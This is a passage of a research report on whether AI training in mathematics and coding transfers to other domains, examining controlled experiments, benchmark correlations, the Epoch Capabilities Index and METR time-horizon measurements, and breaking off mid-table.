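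Lyu took four released models with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics, and compared each with the model it was trained from on multiple-choice tests in other fields. The math-trained models scored 22.5 points higher on average when Lyu used scoring programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 points higher when a single program rescored the same outputs and accepted any clearly stated answer, boxed or not. Answer format therefore accounted for 82% of the apparent transfer. These figures depend on Lyu's prompts and choice of scoring programs, and do not correct any published result. One program that also searched the text for letters was less affected by format. In a larger pair, with 32 billion parameters, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain because the original model already boxed its answers when asked, but one pair can't show whether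 size made the difference.

*When Domains Interact* shows signs of the same problem. Its science test, GPQA, offers four options per question, so guessing should score 25%. The untrained model scored about 10%, which suggests that the program often failed to find an answer. After mathematics training the model scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so the 9-point gain is poor evidence that mathematics helped with science. The reported gains in mathematics are probably too large as well. The untrained model scored about 40% on the mathematics test, but another team, discussed below, measured it at 71.6% on the same test. In a separate evaluation in *When Domains Interact*, the mathematics-trained model scored 82.8%. Comparing scores across papers is rough, but it suggests a gain nearer 11 points than 26. The logic result is much more reliable, because a change of format could not take a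 model to 98% on problems it could not solve.

Format is also one of the first things a model learns. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that a model rewarded only for laying out its mathematics properly improved as fast over the first 15 training steps as one rewarded for correct answers, then stopped improving. Gains from very short training runs are therefore especially likely to reflect format rather than skill.

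Gupta and Joshi report that even random rewards, which carry no information, raised one Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for about 4%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that much of the apparent gain only returned the model to its score without the prompt template.

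If random rewards can raise a mathematics score by 21 points, a similar rise after training on puzzles is weak evidence that the puzzles helped. This doesn't refute the matrices above, because they used different models, although most also relied on Qwen models. But a good transfer experiment should include a copy of the model trained on random rewards as a control, like the placebo in a drug trial.

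### Which domains help the others

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much training on each of six domains, with 1,000 problems from each, improved performance in the others. Mathematics was among the least helpful domains to train on. It raised the score for predicting a program's output by only 5.0 points, while training on tables raised it by 14.6.

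The researchers also compared how training in each domain changes the model's parameters. If two domains change them in similar directions, training in one should help the other. The changes from mathematics and coding aligned weakly with those from every other domain, and often went in the opposite direction. The researchers think this is because the model had already trained heavily in both, so more practice sharpens a skill it already has and does little for anything else. They then wrote a training schedule that favoured the domains with the best-aligned changes, which raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 33.9%, against 31.8% for choosing domains at random. The gain is modest but suggests that the measured alignment reflects real transfer between domains.

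Other experiments suggest that training on mathematics transfers better than training on coding. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) compared versions of a reasoning model trained on each alone. The mathematics-only version scored 68.6% on a coding test, close to the coding-only version's 70.8%. The gap was larger on a mathematics competition, where the coding-only version scored 79.2% and the mathematics-only version 83.1%. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics helped them choose between programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. The paper notes that software tests are a noisier reward, so the difference may come from the reward rather than from anything about code.

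These results are compatible if training on mathematics transfers better than training on coding but worse than training on tables. But the matrices don't fully agree. Cheng's team found that predicting a program's output required training on that task, yet in the later study training on tables improved it a good deal. It is well established that transfer is uneven, but which domains help which seems to vary between experiments.

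### From checkable work to open-ended work

Hilton's argument requires that training in mathematics also improve performance on tasks without a single right answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested for transfer in both directions using Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained one copy on 5,000 competition mathematics prompts, with a program checking the answers. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended conversation prompts, with scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer.

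| Test | Untrained | Mathematics with a checker | Conversation with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Conversation training improved mathematics performance almost as much as mathematics training did. Mathematics training helped conversation less, producing about 45% of the gain from conversation training on one conversation test and 71% on the other. More checkable data didn't close the gap, since an earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the mathematics-trained model.

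The experiment varied the prompts and the reward separately. Using the reward model on mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. The large gains came from combining the reward model with open-ended prompts.

Format explains little of the mathematics gain. The researchers sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that only 1.8% of the untrained model's answers had sound reasoning but the wrong format, while 26.6% had faulty reasoning. After training on either domain, the share with faulty reasoning fell to about 20%.

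This weakly supports Hilton's expectation of partial transfer. The untrained model had never learned to act as an assistant, so part of its improvement in conversation may just be learning to reply to a request. The conversation prompts cover many subjects, and the reward model may give higher scores to correct reasoning, so the copy trained on them probably got some reasoning practice too. Language models judged both conversation tests, and writing a good chat reply is very different from managing a project for six months.

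### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Developers can also train a model by imitation, known as supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce worked solutions, often from a stronger model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning by training a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. Both methods greatly improved its mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised its coding score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. Its score on a test of following instructions stayed at about 70% after reinforcement learning but fell to 42.3% after imitation. The paper found the same contrast in more than 20 models released by other developers.

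For a forecaster, this would mean that a high mathematics score from an imitator is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from a model trained by reinforcement learning. But the summary measure that Huan's team uses needs care:

transfer index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

One imitation-trained model has an index of +741.5 for other reasoning tasks. The divisor is small because the model barely improved at mathematics, and the index would be negative without one planning test, on which the untrained model had scored 10.7%.

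Later work suggests that much of the contrast came from how researchers had set up the imitation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, got the same disappointing result after one pass through the training data, but they continued to eight passes. Scores outside mathematics dipped and then recovered, and coding ended at 55.1%, up from 37.5% before training. Even worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game improved coding, probably because they demonstrate habits such as checking a step and abandoning a failed approach. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions but not the habits. The training also made the models more likely to produce harmful content.

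Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the comparison was also unfair because reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem and imitation only one solution. With equal numbers of samples, imitation transferred about as well, and with a good mixture of sources it transferred better. However, 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the imitator was copying that method's results. Format probably distorts this comparison as well. In the team's first experiments, one imitation-trained model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, which is worse than guessing.

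Training a model to imitate examples can still weaken its other abilities when the examples are one-sided. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model to imitate counterexamples to false mathematical claims. The share of true theorems it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero, because every claim in its training had been false. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward then raised that share to about 65%. The training method therefore matters, but knowing which method a developer used is not enough on its own to predict transfer.

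### Small models and short runs

None of these controlled experiments used a frontier model. Most used models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the training runs were brief. Each of Yin's runs on the 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on eight processors. Brief training can exaggerate transfer if the model has mainly learned a format, or understate it if the scores are still in the dip that Ren's team found.

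A few results suggest that transfer persists in larger and more competent models. Cheng and colleagues found much the same matrix at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion. *ROSS* (2026) reports on a 35-billion-parameter model that had already been trained extensively, which makes it a closer stand-in for a frontier system. Further training on mathematics improved every coding and instruction-following score measured, while further training on code left mathematics scores roughly unchanged.

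Training on harder problems may transfer less to other domains. Cheng's team found that a model trained mainly on difficult mathematics scored 5.9 points higher on a competition test than a model trained on a mix of difficulties, but 9.2 points lower on an easy coding test. If frontier developers also concentrate on hard problems, experiments with easier ones may overstate how much their models' training transfers.

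There appears to be little public evidence on transfer at frontier scale. The leading companies could test for it, and the results would help them decide what to train on. But they train the models they release on many domains together, so outsiders who see mathematics and coding improve at the same time can't tell whether training in one improved the other.

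## How closely scores in different domains move together

Outsiders can't run transfer experiments on frontier models, but they can compare the models' published scores. If models that do well in mathematics also do well in coding and science, a forecaster might learn almost as much from one domain as from all of them. Published scores in different domains do largely move together. But part of this pattern comes from comparing new models with old ones, and that part isn't evidence that a jump in one domain will spread to others.

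### Rank correlation

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no relation. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models. That suits benchmarks, because scores bunch together as models approach a test's maximum. To calculate it, put the n models in order on each test, take the difference d between each model's two positions, and apply this formula:

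rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in mathematics, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in coding. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between every pair of 17 benchmarks (15 according to its methods note) and found a median of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. On these figures, a benchmark from another category is nearly as good a guide to how models rank as a second benchmark from the same category.

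The true gap between same-field and cross-field correlations may be larger than the measured 0.79 versus 0.68, because two tests in the "other" category count as a same-field pair even if they have little in common. The estimates for individual pairs are also rough, because Epoch required each pair to have only five models in common. With five models, a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

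### How shared progress inflates the figures

Epoch's more serious warning about its own numbers is that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The scores for METR's time-horizon measure, for example, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, a clearly better model released in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more chance to differ from those of other benchmarks.

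Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a time trend, which is the same for both tests, and a separate part that has nothing to do with the other test. Across all the models, the trend has a variance of 4 (variance is a measure of spread) and each separate part has a variance of 1. Then:

correlation = shared variance ÷ total variance = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

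The trend is identical for models released on the same date, so their scores differ only in the separate parts, and the correlation is zero. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate strongly across a whole school but hardly at all within one class.

A bellwether domain has to help predict scores in other domains better than the date alone does. In the invented example, charts of mathematics and coding scores would look almost the same, but a jump in mathematics above its usual trend would be no reason to expect a jump in coding.

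Real scores are not as bad as that. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models on five tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science). For each test, Krakauer fitted a straight line through the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the test. The distances still correlated positively for every pair of tests, at 0.71 on average, so a model that was good at mathematics for its release date tended to be good at the other subjects too.

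Subtracting a straight-line trend from the scores doesn't remove all the effects of time, because progress has sometimes sped up. It also doesn't remove other reasons why one model may be better than another at everything. For example, a developer with more money can train a larger model on more data, and that model will beat a cheaper one released the same week on almost any test.

### From correlations to a general factor

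Principal component analysis compares all the tests at once instead of in pairs. The analyst standardizes each test's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, then gives each test a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most across models, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most, under the same constraint, among those uncorrelated with all earlier components.

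Each component accounts for a share of the total variance. If the first component has a large share and all its weights are positive, it is a general factor, and a single number for each model is enough to predict much of the table. When K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If five tests are unrelated, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance in their scores. In the invented example, where five tests share only the time trend, it explains 84%, even though no test would help predict another among models released on the same date. A large first component is therefore weak evidence that domains share more than a time trend, unless the analysis adjusts for release dates.

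Psychologists have argued about general factors since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. As Krakauer recounts, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human scores, but researchers still dispute what it represents. It could be a single mental ability, or it could arise because each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them.

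The first component accounts for 90% of the variance in Krakauer's five tests, and for 77% after adjusting for release date. Krakauer then subtracts the first component from the unadjusted scores and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same figure. Because the five tests have almost equal weights, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to be near −0.25.

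Difficulty seems to separate these tests more than subject does. After adjustment for date, scores in grade-school mathematics correlate at 0.90 with scores in writing short programs, and competition mathematics correlates at 0.86 with postgraduate science. Grade-school mathematics and postgraduate science correlate at only 0.47. The easier mathematics test therefore groups with coding, and the harder one with postgraduate science. This is probably because only the hard tests can still show improvement once models approach the top score on the easy ones. For a forecaster, the difficulty of a mathematics test may matter as much as the choice of mathematics as a domain.

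Krakauer also compared models released within the same period, which is another way to limit the effect of time. This analysis leaves out the science test.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

When Krakauer instead adds each new model to all the earlier ones, the first component's share never falls below 90%. The old models keep the share high, which obscures any change among the newest ones.

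The paper attributes the fall in the table to developers starting to specialise, especially with models trained to reason at length. That may be right, but the last row can't show it because it covers only four models on four tests. Random scores for a sample that small would often give the first component more than half the variance, and Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a change. By late 2024 the best models were also close to the maximum on several of these tests, so the remaining differences between them were partly noise, which lowers correlations even without specialisation.

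Model size is another possible source of the general factor. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examines whether benchmark scores measure the abilities researchers say they measure, which social scientists call construct validity. Kearns found that the dominant factor in a standard analysis of OpenLLM Leaderboard results appears to be largely a proxy for the number of parameters in the model, with larger models scoring higher.

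In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. The model also allows for some measurement error. It removes the dominant factor and fits the results more simply. It also predicts scores on unfamiliar tests better than an existing method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size.

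If model size explains the general factor, it is a shared cause that makes scores in one domain evidence about scores in another. Size would also give earlier warning than any score, since a company chooses a model's size before training it. But leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, and some recent gains have come from reinforcement learning rather than from larger models.

### A weaker second component

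Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for variation in scores that general capability doesn't explain, using a much more varied set of tests. His *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written around the release of Google's Gemini 3, analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. He included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

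The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even: 0.30 for postgraduate science, 0.29 for a coding test, 0.28 for competition mathematics and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The component was therefore close to a plain average of the tests.

Burnham compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The second component was only slightly larger than chance would produce, and the later ones looked like noise. The second component gave large positive weights to agentic tests, in which a model does tasks such as operating a computer or office work, and negative weights to two vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

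### Deep and contingent explanations

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the work.

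The two worlds differ in what a forecaster should expect:

| | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| A field for which nobody has trained models | Improves along with the others | Improves little |
| A developer that neglects mathematics | Still gets better at mathematics | Falls behind in mathematics |
| An unusual new test | Ranks models much as other tests do | May rank them quite differently |
| A sudden jump in one domain | Signals progress in most domains | Signals effort in that domain |
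| A fall in spending on specialised data | Slows progress less | Ends progress field by field |

In a deep world, almost any domain could be a bellwether, so forecasters could choose the cheapest to measure. In a contingent world, they would learn more from which domains developers are buying data for.

Benchmark data barely distinguish the two because both predict a large first component. Burnham treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics without further work. Burnham thinks the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence. Even this is inconclusive, because training on such data might also improve performance elsewhere.

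AI progress has sometimes been confined to one domain and sometimes spread across many. AlphaGo was skilled only at go, while early language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. The controlled experiments on transfer found that training in one domain helps some others a great deal and some hardly at all, which suggests that today's models fall between these two cases.

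Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual and checking whether their scores follow the general factor. This would be the most direct test, but companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual. Researchers also tend to notice and promote new tests on which the best models do badly. A collection of such tests would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

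Progress wouldn't necessarily be slow in a contingent world. Burnham sees no limit in principle to how many tasks developers can train for, and expects broad improvement to continue as long as they can afford the training.

### Why the analyses give different answers

The number of tests explains almost none of the difference between a general factor that accounts for 90% of the variance and one that accounts for half. By the formula above, a 90% share on five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.87, and forty tests with the same average correlation would still give a share of 88%.

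The choice of tests matters far more. All five of Krakauer's tests can be answered with a short piece of text or code. Epoch's collection also includes watching videos and playing Factorio, a game about building factories. When the tasks are more varied, a single number can account for less of the variation in scores. A forecaster who had only Krakauer's tests could not tell that a model was poor at operating a computer.

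Krakauer and Burnham also handled missing scores differently. Krakauer started with 39 models and dropped the 20 that were missing at least one of the five test scores. Burnham filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. This probably makes scores on different tests seem to move together more closely than they do, because the estimates rely on the assumption that models with similar scores on some tests will have similar scores on others. The filled gaps are therefore unlikely to explain why Burnham's general factor is smaller.

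Adding people to the comparison changes the result again. Researchers outside Epoch have fitted a version of the ECI with four skills instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. They included groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. Most people find certain visual puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on postgraduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale of difficulty can fit both.

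The number of skills depends partly on the analysts' assumptions, because about 94% of the possible scores were missing. Repeated runs of the analysis settled on different skills until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The fourth skill may just reflect a period of time, because the tests that define it most clearly were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier. Still, the four-skill version predicted left-out scores much better than the single scale did, so one number does lose information, at least when people are placed on the same scale as models.

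### How the ECI works

The ECI has to compare models that share no benchmarks, because most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks by using models scored on several of them. If one model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, the new one is probably harder. With enough of these overlaps, Epoch AI can place models from 2023 and 2026 on the same scale.

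The index predicts the score of a model with capability C on a test with difficulty D and slope a:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises above that point. On an invented test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, a model at 140 would score 18% and a model at 160 would score 82%. Improving from 170 to 180 would add less than four percentage points, because the test is nearly saturated. The same model can score very differently on tests of different difficulty. GPT-5 mini, at about 142 on the index, scored 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's data.

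A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring predicted scores closest to actual ones. Epoch AI then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still excel in its own field. Developers can also raise a model's ECI by training it for popular benchmarks.

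An index is evidence for a general factor only if it predicts the benchmark scores well, since the method would produce one number per model from any data. Burnham found that the index predicts them very well. The median rank correlation between the index and its component benchmarks is 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are high partly because the index is built from the same benchmarks.

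### Mathematics and software in the newest models

Single-domain versions of the index allow a more current test of how closely domains agree. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in one domain. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but worse on other tests.

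These versions can't show whether mathematics has been improving faster than everything else, which is what a forecaster would most like to know. The general index sets the difficulty of the mathematics tests by how well models at each level of general capability do on them. If every model suddenly improved at mathematics, the method would tend to treat the tests as easier. As a result, all the domain scores rise at about the same overall pace, though they can still show when one model or company is unusually strong in a domain.

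Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports results for two leading models of autumn 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, with a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. Each company therefore led in one of the two domains that forecasters watch most.

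These gaps are easier to judge when converted into time. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or roughly 1.25 points a month. At that pace, Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress, and Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software equals about two and a half. Gaps of a few months are small for someone who wants years of warning, but they matter a good deal if the outcome is less than a year away.

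The smaller gap may not be real. Recent models' general scores are uncertain by around three points either way, and a domain score usually rests on fewer tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, reported that Astra got the same score as Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. However, errors in a test's estimated difficulty affect both models, so Epoch may know the gap between them more precisely than either score. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) cites direct comparison of models as one reason for changing how Epoch calculates the index.

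A gap that recurs from one generation to the next is less likely to be noise. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better in software than their general scores predicted. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to Astra, came first overall but was again weak at software engineering. In a purely deep world, a company's models wouldn't keep the same strengths and weaknesses from one generation to the next.

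But such weaknesses can disappear quickly. By spring 2026, the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath as recently as early 2026. Fable 5 scored 88%, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score is from a revised version of the test, but the revision is unlikely to explain so large a change. Anthropic may have worked specifically on mathematics, or mathematics may have improved as part of a general improvement. Either way, a forecaster who had treated the earlier weakness as a lasting limit would have been wrong within months.

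Benchmark scores that agree with each other also don't necessarily match performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

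## Long autonomous tasks as an indicator and a common scale

METR measures AI capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes 50% of the time. Most people know roughly what an hour's work is, whereas a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. If the same unit suits programming, office work and driving, a forecaster can use it to estimate how many months one domain trails another.

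### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick the shell script (a file of commands) from a list of four files. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting part of a slow trading program to run on a graphics chip takes eight hours. METR gets from such tasks to a horizon in four steps:

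1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary mean would.
2. Each model makes about eight attempts at every task, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. An automatic check scores each attempt, and METR counts it as a success or a failure.
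3. A computer fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the model's results, plotted against the logarithm of task length.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The ECI uses the same shape of curve, but it infers difficulty from the models' scores instead of from human working time. On METR's tasks, β averages about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 86% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour ones. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

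A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can't tell from the horizon alone which group a particular job belongs to.

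### The trend and the latest horizons

Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that horizons had doubled every 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, found faster growth among recent models, with a doubling time of 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

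| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra warns against taking the 12 hours literally. The interval is so wide because few tasks were hard enough to challenge the model. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time. By May 2026, METR's results page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

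METR has since added longer tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR can still measure current models, but most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, so its measurements depend more on judgements about how long the work would take.

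Forecasts based on the earlier trend have been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon is 40 hours in late 2026, reaching 167 hours would take 2.1 doublings, or about seven months at the latest rate.

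That calculation assumes that horizons measured on different sets of tasks are comparable, but they are only roughly comparable. When METR revised its tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and the first GPT-4's fell by 35%. For the same models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because of the new tasks.

### Why the horizon is not separate evidence from coding

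METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The goal and the standard of success are fully stated in advance, and a computer can score the results. A time horizon is therefore closer to a measure of how much coding work a model can do unaided than of autonomy in general.

This matters when a forecaster combines signals. If two independent signals each have a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 9. If the second signal repeats the first, the combined ratio is still 3. A rise in coding scores and a rise in METR's time horizon are closer to the second case, so counting both in full would exaggerate the warning.

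The horizon does add information, though, because long tasks expose weaknesses that short programming problems rarely reveal. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's, although o1 was failing on harder tasks. Recovering from mistakes is useful in most jobs, so getting better at it is a plausible shared cause of progress in coding and other fields.

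Developers can also train for this kind of task. *How to game the METR plot* argues that doing well on a few of the longest tasks, by luck or overfitting, can raise a model's horizon considerably, because the original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The assumed logistic curve also turns a small change in success on long tasks into a large change in the estimated horizon. METR's larger suite reduces the effect of any single task, but developers can still train on similar tasks.

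Some evidence suggests that the trend extends beyond METR's tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a different benchmark, using models from June 2023 to February 2026. But a language model estimated how long the tasks would take humans, and the benchmark consists of machine-learning tasks.

### Nine benchmarks on one scale

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. Where scores were available for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard ones, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. Where it had only an overall percentage, it assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that percentage, given the spread of task lengths. On METR's own tasks,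 this shortcut gave horizons that were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Different method | About 20 months |

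Visual computer use means operating ordinary programs or websites through the screen, by clicking and typing. METR used the OSWorld and WebArena benchmarks for it. For driving, METR worked from the average time between failures on the road. It did not find growth clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

The estimates of human time behind these figures vary a lot in quality. For one set of contest mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how long test-takers should spend on each question, partly from having sat the exam four times. For OSWorld, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations, adjusted upwards because people completed only about 72% of the tasks. A twofold error in a horizon would hardly affect a 50-fold gap, but it could change whether mathematics or software has the longer horizon.

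The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem because it may favour fast-moving domains here too, as METR acknowledges. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the nine benchmarks mostly don't test.

### Turning a gap into a lag

A ratio between horizons becomes a lag once it is expressed as a number of doublings:

lag = log₂(gap) × doubling time of the later domain

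If the time horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter than for software, it needs about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50) to reach software's current level. At four months per doubling, that takes about 23 months, close to METR's estimate of two years. The table shows the lag in months for other gaps and growth rates.

| Gap | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
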